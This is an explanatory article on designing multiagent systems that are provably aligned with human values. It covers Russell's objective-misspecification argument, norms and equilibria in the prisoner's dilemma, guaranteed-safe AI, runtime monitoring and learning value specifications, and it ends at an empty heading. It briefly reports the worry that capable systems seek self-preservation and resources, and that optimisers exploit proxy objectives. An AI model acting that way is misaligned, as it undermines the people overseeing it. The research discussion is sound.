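# Designing multiagent systems that are provably aligned with human values

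## Where the problem comes from and the terms it needs

A multiagent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Examples include the traders on an electronic exchange and the drivers, passengers and dispatch software of a ride-hailing service. Designing such a system to be provably aligned with human values means specifying mathematically what people want from it, then proving that it behaves that way. In this literature, a value is a standard, such as fairness or safety, by which people judge some actions or states of the world to be better than others. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the agents and their surroundings, and it holds only under that model's assumptions.

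### Russell's comment of 2014

The phrase "provably aligned" comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited replies. Lanier (2014) argued that talk of machines taking over distracts from the plainer danger of devices that can do physical harm, whoever or whatever controls them. In the passages of his reply that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reprinted, Russell sets aside the idea that machines might become conscious. He worries instead about a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of an objective that a person has specified badly.

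Russell's main technical point in the comment is that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, he wrote, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

In an invented example, a controller divides 100 units of water between a farm and the river that runs past it. Its objective is the harvest, which grows with every unit the farm receives, and doesn't include the level of the river. The best plan for that objective is to send all 100 units to the farm and leave the river dry, even though nobody programmed the controller to harm the river. The harm depends on the controller being able to trade river water for harvest. If the farm and river had separate supplies, it would have no reason to touch the river,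 which is presumably why Russell wrote "often". The harm also depends on how well the controller optimises. A less capable controller that stopped at 60 units would have left 40 units in the river, so the same faulty objective does more damage as the optimiser improves.

Adding the river to the objective can fix this case. The general problem is that people care about many things, and Russell thought human values "(at best) very difficult to pin down". He was also concerned that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, simply because both help with almost any task.

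From this he concluded that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He thought it should treat alignment as an ordinary part of AI, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of fusion. He also remarked that people would need to solve the problem even for relatively unintelligent systems that operate among humans. That remark has turned out to be a good guide to later research, because researchers can currently prove much only about small, simple systems.

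Russell knew how the phrase sounded. In an interview the next year, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called it deliberately provocative, since it joins two terms, "provably" and "human values", that seem incompatible. What he hoped to prove was fairly modest. People's behaviour reveals their values to some extent, so one might show that a machine will pick up most of them, and that a machine with the basics right cannot be very harmful. Some leftovers would remain that the machine does not understand or on which people disagree among themselves. (He later proposed, in the abstract of a talk, Stanford FSI's *Provably beneficial AI* (2017), that designers should make machines explicitly uncertain about what people want.)

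### From one optimiser to many agents

Russell's argument concerns one machine with one objective. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, credit his call with giving rise to the value alignment problem. They list the research that followed on how machines can learn values, how to combine individuals' values into those of a group, how to argue about values, and how to select norms (the rules of a system) so that behaviour under them accords with values. Much of this research makes sense only when there are many agents and no one person writes the objective for all of them.

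That is normal in an online marketplace. In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues consider systems like Uber and Amazon, which participants enter and leave as they please. The operator cannot see how participants make decisions. They may be incompetent or malevolent, and they may work for different principals. But the operator does control the rules, so Noriega and colleagues treat value alignment as a design problem. The designer chooses values, builds them into the system's governance and any artificial agents the operator runs, then assesses the result. Lanier had asked for something similar. He wanted society to find arrangements under which people do no harm with dangerous devices, whether or not software is involved. Rules that bind every participant, regardless of its inner workings, are one such arrangement.

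In *Value alignment* (2021), first presented at a workshop in 2019, Sierra, Osman and colleagues distinguish three approaches to getting values into such a system. The first works through guidelines, standards and certification. The second, value-based design, includes values as design requirements from the start, alongside the usual ones. The third, for which they cite Russell, holds that designers should make autonomous entities provably comply with values.

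Sierra and colleagues apply provable compliance to online systems in which norms regulate a shared space. Agents in that space are subject to the norms but may act on their own values, which need not match the system's. Russell wanted the machine to have the right values, whereas a designer of norms can hope for acceptable behaviour from agents that lack them. The designer therefore has to predict what self-interested agents will do under the norms, and much of the mathematics in this field goes into that prediction.

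*Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) divides the work into four challenges. Value identification means finding out which values matter in a given system, how they relate to one another and how important each is. Value aggregation means deriving the values of a collective from those of its members, who may disagree. In value-aware decision-making, an agent that knows its own values and those of its community has to choose what to do next. The last challenge, called the ethical multiagent system problem, is to produce evidence that the whole system stays aligned over a sustained period, even as its users' values change.

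A proof belongs mostly to the last of these, but any mistake in identifying or aggregating values carries over into it. If the designers of a neighbourhood-help service misunderstand what its members mean by fairness, a flawless proof will establish the wrong thing. So the provable approach cannot really replace the others. Osman and d'Inverno present their programme as a complement to value-sensitive design, an established practice in which designers consult the people a technology affects. Designers using that practice evaluate a system offline, and Osman and d'Inverno want to add a mechanism that computes the degree of alignment online.

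### The basic concepts

An online auction illustrates most of the terms. An agent is anything that observes some of its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a bidder who sees the current price and decides whether to raise it. The auction with all its bidders is a multiagent system. Noriega and colleagues find two components in any such system, the active agents and the environment that enables and governs their interactions. In an auction, the environment would be the website with its bidding form and closing time. If some bidders are people and others are programs, the system is hybrid. This mixture may matter less to the designer than whether the participants are opaque. Noriega and colleagues note that their actual assumption is opacity, meaning that the system has no access to how a participant decides. This can be true of programs written by outsiders as well as of people.

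A state is a description of the system at one moment, containing whatever the model records. In the auction, it could be the highest bid and the bidder's name, such as (50, Ana). When Ben bids 60, the system makes a transition to the state (60, Ben). Sierra and colleagues describe the whole world this way, as a triple (*S*, *A*, *T*), where *S* is a set of states, *A* a set of actions, and *T* a set of transitions, each made up of a starting state, an action and the state that follows. This format makes proof possible. For example, "the highest bid never falls" is a claim about every transition in *T*, and one can check it transition by transition or derive it from the rules.

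A norm is a rule of the system that permits, forbids, requires, rewards or taxes actions. Sierra and colleagues illustrate it with income tax. A worker who has *x* in the bank receives a salary, and in the next state the account holds *x* plus the salary. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the same action leads to another state, in which the account holds *x* plus 0.8 times the salary, so a salary of 1,000 adds only 800. The norm does nothing to the worker's wishes. It changes where the action leads, and an agent that cares about where its actions lead may then choose differently. (Sierra and colleagues go on to define a number for how well a norm serves a value.)

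Reward is the number an agent receives after it acts, and an agent in these models tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Russell's example in the Quanta Magazine interview was DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games with the score as its reward. This kind of learning is called reinforcement learning. It produces a policy, which is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action the agent may take. Choosing at random is also a complete policy, and some of the simulated players in the experiments of Sierra and colleagues follow one, taking each of two actions with probability one half in every state.

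A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep to the right, because either one would cause a crash by switching sides. They are also in equilibrium if both keep to the left.

### A game that goes wrong without a faulty objective

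The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example of agents who each pursue their own best payoff and end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Two agents, α and β, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs that Sierra and colleagues use, with α's payoff first.

| | β cooperates | β defects |
|---|---|---|
| **α cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
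| **α defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a single round, if β cooperates, α gets 6 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If β defects, α gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defecting is better by 3 either way, and this remains true if β chooses at random. When β cooperates with probability *q*, α earns an average of 6*q* by cooperating and 9*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 6*q* + 3 by defecting. So α's best reply is always to defect with certainty. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for β, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

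Mutual defection also gives the two agents the lowest combined payoff, which is 6, compared with 9 if only one defects and 12 if both cooperate. Russell's diagnosis does not quite cover this case, because each agent's reward matches exactly what that agent wants and each agent optimises it without error. The problem comes from how the two objectives interact. A designer who wants the agents to cooperate and get 6 each has to change the payoffs, the rules or the agents' rewards.

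The result holds for one round only. The Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent acting over time, helps show what repetition does. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. Given the present state and action, the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of a reward by γ for every round it has to wait.

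Suppose that α and β play repeatedly, and that β cooperates in the first round and then copies α's previous move. α then faces a Markov decision process with deterministic transitions and two states, "β is about to cooperate" and "β is about to defect". In the first state, α can cooperate, receive 6 and stay there, or defect, receive 9 and move to the second state. In the second state, α can defect, receive 3 and stay there, or cooperate, receive 0 and return to the first state. With discount factor γ, cooperating forever is worth 6/(1 − γ) to α, and defecting forever is worth 9 + 3γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating forever is worth at least as much as defecting forever when γ is at least one half. The same threshold applies when cooperating forever is compared with alternating between defection and cooperation.

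So if both agents use the copying policy and both give the next round at least half the weight of the present one, they are in equilibrium and earn 6 each in every round. But permanent defection by both is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, at any value of γ, so proving that the agents will settle into some equilibrium doesn't prove that they will settle into one that anybody wanted. Also, α faces a Markov decision process only while β's policy stays fixed. If β is learning too, the rewards and transitions that α has learned to expect change as β's policy changes, and guarantees for a single learner in a fixed environment may no longer apply.

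## Stating what is to be proved

No one can prove or refute that an auction is "provably aligned with fairness" until its designer states the model, the assumptions about the agents, the specification and the kind of guarantee. Two designers who fill these in differently make different claims about the same auction, and one claim can be true while the other is false.

A claim can only be about what the model represents. If a state of the auction records only the highest bid and the bidder's name, nobody can use that model to prove that one person never bids under two names, because it doesn't record which person is using each name.

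The assumptions about the agents determine which policies they might follow. A designer might allow any policy, or assume that agents maximise their own rewards or learn by a particular method. A proof often depends mostly on these assumptions, and they are easy to overlook. When Sierra and colleagues compute how well a norm serves a value, they treat all transitions as equally likely. They adopt this assumption for simplicity and point out that it usually doesn't hold for real decisions. Their results are correct for agents that choose uniformly at random among transitions, and may or may not hold for other agents.

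The specification is the formal statement that the proof must establish, such as "no bidder pays more than their own last bid". Turning "fairness" into such a statement is a separate task from proving it.

### Four kinds of guarantee

A designer can require a property to hold on every run, where a run is one complete history of states and actions that the model and the assumptions allow. "The highest bid never falls" is such a claim, and a single run in which the highest bid falls refutes it, however improbable that run is.

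This is often too strong a requirement, so the designer instead proves a quantitative claim, such as that a run has the property with probability at least 0.99, or that the average of some quantity stays below a bound. Probabilities and averages aren't interchangeable. An average loss of 1 unit per run could mean losing exactly 1 unit every time, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise nothing.

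If the agents pursue their own rewards, the designer may care only about what they do once each has found its best reply to the others. The claim is then that every equilibrium has the property or, for a single agent, that every optimal policy has it. Showing that some do is not enough. If the crops can use only 80 of the 100 units of water that the controller divides between a farm and a river, sending the farm 80 units or all 100 produces the same harvest, so both policies are optimal. The first leaves water in the river, but nothing makes the controller choose it. The same problem arises with equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

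Agents that learn don't start at an equilibrium and may never reach one, so a fourth kind of guarantee covers their behaviour in the limit. Under this guarantee, the agents' behaviour gets arbitrarily close to behaviour that has the property as learning continues. Unless the proof also gives a rate of convergence, it doesn't establish how the agents will behave in the first week, or even the first ten years.

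### One round, three verdicts

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma is enough to show how much depends on these choices. As before, α and β get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 9 while the other gets 0. Let the value be equality. Sierra and colleagues offer several formulas for it, and the simplest measures inequality as the difference between the two gains divided by the larger one:

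inequality = |*x* − *y*| / max(*x*, *y*)

They apply this to gains accumulated over many rounds, but it also works for a single round. Inequality is 0 if both agents cooperate, since |6 − 6|/6 = 0, and also if both defect. If only one defects, it is |9 − 0|/9 = 1, the highest possible value.

The claim "the outcome is always equal" is false, because the model allows one agent to cooperate while the other defects.

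Suppose that each agent tosses a fair coin to choose its action. The four outcomes each have probability one quarter, so the expected inequality is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. A designer's promise that the average would be at most 0.5 therefore holds, but a promise of at most 0.4 does not. More generally, if α cooperates with probability *p* and β independently cooperates with probability *q*, the expected inequality is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). If *p* is one half, this equals 0.5 whatever *q* is, so the result is the same when only one agent tosses a coin. The formula also gives 0.18 both for two agents who cooperate 90% of the time and for two who cooperate 10% of the time, even though the first pair earn 5.7 each on average and the second pair 3.3.

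"Every equilibrium is equal" is true. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, and then they get 3 each.

So for the same system and the same value, one claim is false, another holds up to a certain number, and a third is true. An operator could use the third to truthfully advertise this game as provably aligned with equality, even though it describes the worse of the two equal outcomes, in which each agent gets half of what it would get from mutual cooperation.

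A guarantee in the limit needs more than one round. Suppose the agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, and each starts with even odds of defecting and doubles those odds whenever defection would have yielded more. Defection always yields 3 more, so the odds double every round. After five rounds they are 32 to 1, and the expected inequality in the next round is about 0.06. After ten rounds it is about 0.002. These agents provably approach perfect equality by learning never to cooperate.

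### Which object has to meet the specification

The designer must also choose whether the claim applies the standard to each agent's decisions, the norms of the shared space, the rewards, or the collective outcome.

Suppose the designer writes α's program and easily proves that it always cooperates. But β belongs to somebody else, and its best reply is to defect, which leaves α with 0 and β with 9. A correct proof about one agent is therefore compatible with the most unequal outcome in the table. The designer could prevent this by writing both programs, but the operator of an open platform rarely writes both.

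This is a good reason to look at norms instead, as Sierra and colleagues do. One such norm in this game would be a fine of 4 for each defection. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, it yields 6, while defecting yields 5 instead of 9. Against a defector, it yields 0, while defecting yields −1. "Every equilibrium is equal" is still true, but now it describes an outcome of 6 each. The proof assumes that the players want only their own net gain, so it doesn't cover a player who would accept the fine to see the other one lose.

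Adding 4 to a learning agent's reward for cooperating changes its best replies in the same way as the fine does, but without any payment. The designer needs access to the agent's training, which a marketplace operator won't have for programs that outsiders bring.

Finally, the designer can specify the collective outcome directly, for instance that the combined gain is 12. This is probably closest to what people care about, but somebody still has to bring the outcome about through agents, norms or rewards, and the proof has to show that these produce it.

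### The guaranteed-safe programme

Ten years after his comment on Edge, Russell and 16 co-authors published a general scheme for claims of this sort in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Russell and his co-authors contrast this with current practice, in which testers look for unsafe behaviour and developers patch what the testers find. Such testing can miss serious failures. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

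The world model includes assumptions about other agents, since they are part of the system's surroundings. In the example of a self-driving car, it covers the behaviour of other road users and includes models of people's preferences and objectives. The specification is a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. A smaller core of rules applies when the car is in a situation that the model doesn't cover.

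For Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee can be a proof for all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. They are wary of the last kind. On their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, a procedure that would cover every possible input if it ran forever sits at level 6, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where one can stop after a finite time and know how much remains uncovered. Their definition doesn't mention equilibria, although it allows "other comparable assurance". This omission makes sense for a framework about one AI system in an environment, but it is a gap for a designer of norms, because the other agents will change their behaviour in response to whatever rules the designer picks.

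They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. "The combined gain is at least 12" qualifies, but in an open-ended world "make the combined gain as large as possible" does not. This requirement is meant to relieve the pressure to optimise further, which emptied the river in the water example.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the more radical proposal of building provably compliant systems, which are hardware, software, social systems or any combination of these that provably meet a formal specification. The proposal centers on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Finding such a proof can be extremely laborious even for modest programs, but checking one takes little computation. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program, as long as a small,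 trusted checker accepts the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to check actions before they happen. A drone or a chip would carry a "provable contract" and block any action that failed the check. In the terms used here, this is a norm, but it differs from a fine, which a player can pay and still defect. If a device in the prisoner's dilemma allowed only cooperative moves, the model would have no unequal runs, and "the outcome is always equal" would become true. At the top of their hierarchy, Tegmark and Omohundro place contracts that constrain other contracts, and suggest that the highest of these might encode basic human values.

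### Can any model of people carry such a proof?

All of this depends on the model. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", which many engineers find hard to believe.

This doubt predates the programme. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), thought that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revised their theories. Later critics worry more about biology and people than about physics. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, collected their objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers the most substantive to be a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson discusses the proposal for DNA synthesis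 machines that provably can't make a dangerous pathogen. By Ammann's account, he argues that predicting a virus's virulence would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level. Hatfield-Dodds says that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

If one human body is too hard to model, a marketplace full of people looks harder, because people also react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a million safe miles may be weak evidence of a self-driving car's future safety if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. They use this example to argue against relying on tests, but it counts equally against a world model fitted to how people drove before their behavior changed.

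Proponents reply that this objection applies to any strategy for making AI safe, since every strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, but it only supports writing assumptions down and doesn't make any particular assumption true. Proponents also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models are possible. Perhaps they are, but a model inside a future AI doesn't help a designer who has to write down today what the users of a marketplace will do.

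A better reply is that a guarantee can account for the model's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification over *n* steps in the model, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. This is why proponents accept short horizons, after which operators would have to verify the system again or switch it to a safe mode. Critics can ask where the figure for ε comes from when the model is of people. Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

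Ammann puts most weight on the difference between a sound model and a precise one. A model that says only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be entirely correct without predicting the temperature. For the virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and ruling out every sequence that might. That would also exclude some helpful gene therapies. (Omohundro, commenting on her essay, has a simpler answer: let a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences, and prove only that the machine makes nothing else.)

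Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose to specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check the specification against all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, let β be a person about whom the designer assumes nothing. If α defects, it gets 9 or 3, so "α gets at least 3" holds on every run without any model of β's psychology. If α cooperates, it is guaranteed only 0. The method works, but a designer who wants the highest guaranteed gain for α against an unknown human will build an agent that always defects. To justify cooperation, the designer has to assume something about β or change the rules of the game.

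Ammann accepts limits of this kind. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than problems that depend on what individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their differences. For example, if 5,000 pairs of players who choose by tossing a coin play one round, the share of unequal pairs will be between 0.48 and 0.52 more than 99% of the time. But this holds only if the players choose independently. If a rumour persuades all of them to defect, the share falls to zero, however many players there are.

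Runtime monitoring means checking during operation whether the world still matches the model, and handing over to a cautious backup system if it doesn't. This is useful even with a proof, because the proof shows only that the system is safe if the model holds, and the monitor checks whether it does. A commenter on Ammann's essay, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The commenter makes a stronger point in doubting that anyone can find models of open-ended domains that are both sound and informative. Another commenter asks Ammann how one would produce such a model of human psychology, which is the most important question for systems that include people.

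### What people have built

The same critic called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Somebody replied that this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old. More has happened since then, though mostly in software.

Dalrymple directs a research programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2025) published an interview in November about its decision to abort the selection process for the programme's second technical area, which ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists as cancelled. The remaining work on tools had aimed narrowly at assurance for the control of cyber-physical systems (physical equipment run by software), but now covers the verification of software and hardware generally. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* dates the updated plan to May 2026 and attributes the new focus on cybersecurity to the rapid advance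 of AI. The plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified artifacts.

Researchers have also completed some proofs. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case where a neural network learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm as Python code, and his group then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, DeepMind spent four weeks using AI agents to prove security properties of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in those parts. When the researchers ran the system on old versions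 with known flaws, it identified the flaws and the proofs failed, as they should. People gave input and reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier verification by the Signal Foundation sped up the work.

These results count against the view that formal proof is too laborious ever to matter. They are much less relevant to the dispute about world models, because it is fairly easy to state exactly what an addition algorithm or a cryptographic protocol should do, and neither proof needs a theory of how people will behave. Dalrymple himself doesn't sound confident about the harder cases. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told the Guardian the science needed to make advanced systems reliable probably won't arrive in time given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing is to control and mitigate the downsides.

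### Verification and validation

Even if the model is perfect and the proof is correct, the specification can be wrong. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification matches what people want. The two need different kinds of evidence. A verifier can confirm that every equilibrium of the one-round game gives the players an equal outcome, but somebody has to show the players that outcome, 3 each, and ask whether it is what they meant by equality.

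Even specifications that look easy to write can fail to capture what people want. Tegmark and Omohundro remark that it's quite easy to state formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A system could provably meet that specification and still admit a thief who had talked an employee out of her password over the phone, because the password is a valid credential. The owner wanted to keep thieves out, and the specification replaced that goal with one that was easier to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such proxies tend to diverge from what people care about once a capable system optimises for them.

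Proof alone cannot close the gap between a specification and what people meant, because at some point a person has to judge whether a formal statement matches that meaning. Proving that the specification is the right one requires a formal statement of what "right" means, such as a mathematical description of what the players want, and somebody then has to check that description against the players. Proving the description correct would require another formal statement, which would need the same kind of check.

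Learning the specification from behaviour doesn't avoid this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data from most sources fails to single out one reward function. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an α that wants as much as possible for itself will always defect. So will an α that wants β to get as little as possible, since β gets 6 or 9 when α cooperates and only 0 or 3 when α defects. An observer can't tell which of the two α is, however many rounds they watch, though the difference could matter a great deal in some other game.

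Validation can still be done well or badly. Ammann argues that an explicit specification at least allows many different people to inspect it, and she and Dalrymple's group both want AI systems to help find its flaws. The group suggests, for example, searching for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. For the game, one candidate might be "equal gains" and another "equal gains, with no outcome available that both players would prefer". These differ only on mutual defection, so that is the outcome to ask the players about.

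Who gets to judge is a separate question. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally decide how much risk a specification allows, and ARIA invited social scientists and lawyers to work on how representative processes could govern the technology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a contract could define the voting procedure for changing other contracts. A proof could then show that a change had passed the required vote, but not that the voters had chosen well.

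## Writing human values as properties that can be checked

To specify a value, someone has to turn a word such as "fairness" into something a program can evaluate. One way is to state which situations the value favours over others. Another is to break the value down into measurable properties. Both take a lot of work by hand, so some researchers now try to learn the specification from people's choices and comparisons.

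### A value as a preference between two states

Sierra and colleagues define a value through an agent's preferences between states. For an agent α, a value *v* and two states *s* and *s*′, they write Prfᵅᵥ(*s*, *s*′) for how much α prefers *s*′ to *s* with respect to *v*. This number lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if α prefers *s*′, negative if α prefers *s*, and 0 if α prefers neither. The definition includes the agent because two people who both care about privacy can still compare the same two states differently.

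To get these numbers, Sierra and colleagues give each value a set of relevant properties, Φᵥ. For equality between men and women, the set could contain equal salaries and equal parental leave. It wouldn't contain the property that engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. The preference then depends only on how far each state satisfies the set:

Prfᵥ(*s*, *s*′) = *f*(P(*s* ⊨ Φᵥ), P(*s*′ ⊨ Φᵥ))

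Here P(*s* ⊨ Φᵥ) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which *s* has the properties in Φᵥ. Sierra and colleagues let the designer choose *f* and how to measure P. The simplest *f* subtracts the first degree from the second. A reform that raises the degree from 0.3 to 0.8 then scores 0.5, and repealing it scores −0.5.

The general definition allows choices of *f* that make preferences circular. An agent could prefer *s*′ to *s* by 0.5, a third state *s*″ to *s*′ by 0.5, and *s* to *s*″ by 0.5. A system that cycled through these states forever would improve at every step yet keep returning to where it started. Subtraction rules this out, because the gains and losses around any cycle add up to zero. A designer who prefers another formula should check for such cycles before proving anything about average improvement.

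Sierra and colleagues openly make the consequentialist assumption that the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it. Only the states count, not how the system got from one to another. Critics of the whole approach object mainly to this.

### From a label to a measurable property

Osman and d'Inverno are more concerned with where the properties come from. They represent values as a taxonomy (*N*, *E*, *I*), a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. The nodes in *N* include labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", and properties that a program can check in a given state. Each arrow in *E* runs from a more general concept to a more specific one. A node can have several parents, so one property could belong under both fairness and reciprocity. The function *I* gives every node an importance,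 on a scale that they do not specify.

Their example comes from a system they built for mutual-aid communities, whose members help one another with everyday tasks. Fairness there means that no member asks for significantly more help than they have volunteered. The corresponding property is that a member asks for help at most 125% as many times as they have given it, so someone who has helped eight times may ask up to ten times. A program can check this by counting entries in a log.

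A member can respect this limit and still be unfair. Suppose Omar has helped with eight ten-minute errands and has asked ten times for help that took somebody four hours each time. He has given 80 minutes and received 40 hours, but he is exactly at the limit. Or suppose he gives help as substantial as the help he gets, but only to neighbours he likes, and ignores every request from the one immigrant family on the street. His count is the same as if he had helped everybody.

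The limit also restricts people whom few would call unfair. A member who has helped four times and then breaks her leg exceeds the limit with her sixth request. A newcomer who hasn't helped anyone yet can't ask for anything. If the operator enforced the limit strictly from the first day, when nobody has helped anybody, no one could make the first request, so the community would always satisfy the property without anyone ever helping anyone.

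The operator can fix these faults by counting hours, exempting the first few requests, and comparing how often each member turns down different groups. But each fix requires the system to record more, and members might not want a log of whom they refused. A better grounding for fairness (the measurable properties that give it meaning in this system) can therefore reduce members' privacy.

People can also agree on a label and draw opposite conclusions from it. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe a factory that pollutes a region. One person defends it because it brings the community jobs and prosperity, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. A taxonomy would place both properties, employment and clean surroundings, under the same label, and would show that the two people differ over importance. This is useful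 to know, although it doesn't settle the argument. The taxonomy has no arrow for conflict between values, however. Tzeng and Dignum prefer to start from the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which values form a system where some support each other and others pull apart, as power and achievement do against benevolence. (They concede that this theory may oversimplify and may overstate how universal its values are.)

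Osman and d'Inverno would rather have an AI system propose a taxonomy and let people approve or reject parts of it, because writing one would take ordinary users too much time. Existing programs that estimate people's values from product reviews or tweets mostly produce only labels, not the properties needed for a proof.

### Learning the grounding and the weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn both parts. They start with a list of value labels and first learn a grounding, which here is a function for each value that scores how well a course of action promotes it. Then they learn each agent's value system, the relative importance it gives to those values. They assume that all agents share the grounding and that each agent ranks its options by a weighted sum of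 the scores.

In one example, a driver chooses between two routes across a city. The route through the centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the centre totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the highway because its total is higher, even though it is less efficient. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the weights mean little without the units. If sustainability were measured in units twice as large, its scores would halve to −1.0 and −0.6, and the same weights would favour the centre, by −4.6 to −4.8.

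It follows that the learner needs to know how much better one route is than another on each value. If it knew only that the centre wins on efficiency and the highway on sustainability, it couldn't predict this driver's choice. So the training data consist of pairs of routes with a number *y* between 0 and 1 for each value:

*y* = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(A′))

A and A′ are the two routes' scores on that value, and a *y* of one half means they are equally good. For the centre against the highway, *y* is about 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. Working backwards from these numbers gives score differences of 0.3 and −0.8. With weights of 2 and 1, these add up to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the highway again scores higher overall. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a learner that perfectly fits such data recovers the true scores up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice, provided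 that a chain of comparisons connects all the routes. The proof covers only the routes in the data, unless the scores are a linear function of known features. The researchers suggest that people could rate each route on a scale and that the designer could calculate an approximate *y* from the ratings.

The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. The algorithm adjusts the weights until a policy optimal under those weights visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the agent does.

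Two simulations tested the method. In one, a firefighter in a burning building acts on professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives above all else). In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. On 1,000 random pairs of runs, the learned groundings gave the right preference at least 98% of the time for the firefighters and every time for the drivers. The firefighters' weights were correct to within about 0.002.

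The algorithm did not recover the drivers' weights. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The algorithm found 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, yet its policy chose the same routes as the driver from every starting point, apart from ties. This happened because fast roads in this network also save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who cares about the environment choose similar routes. The learned weights also predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes, which is good enough for predicting traffic as it is now. But if cars changed so that the fast roads used more fuel, a planner who relied on these weights would wrongly expect the driver to give up some speed for sustainability.

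### Learning the values of a society

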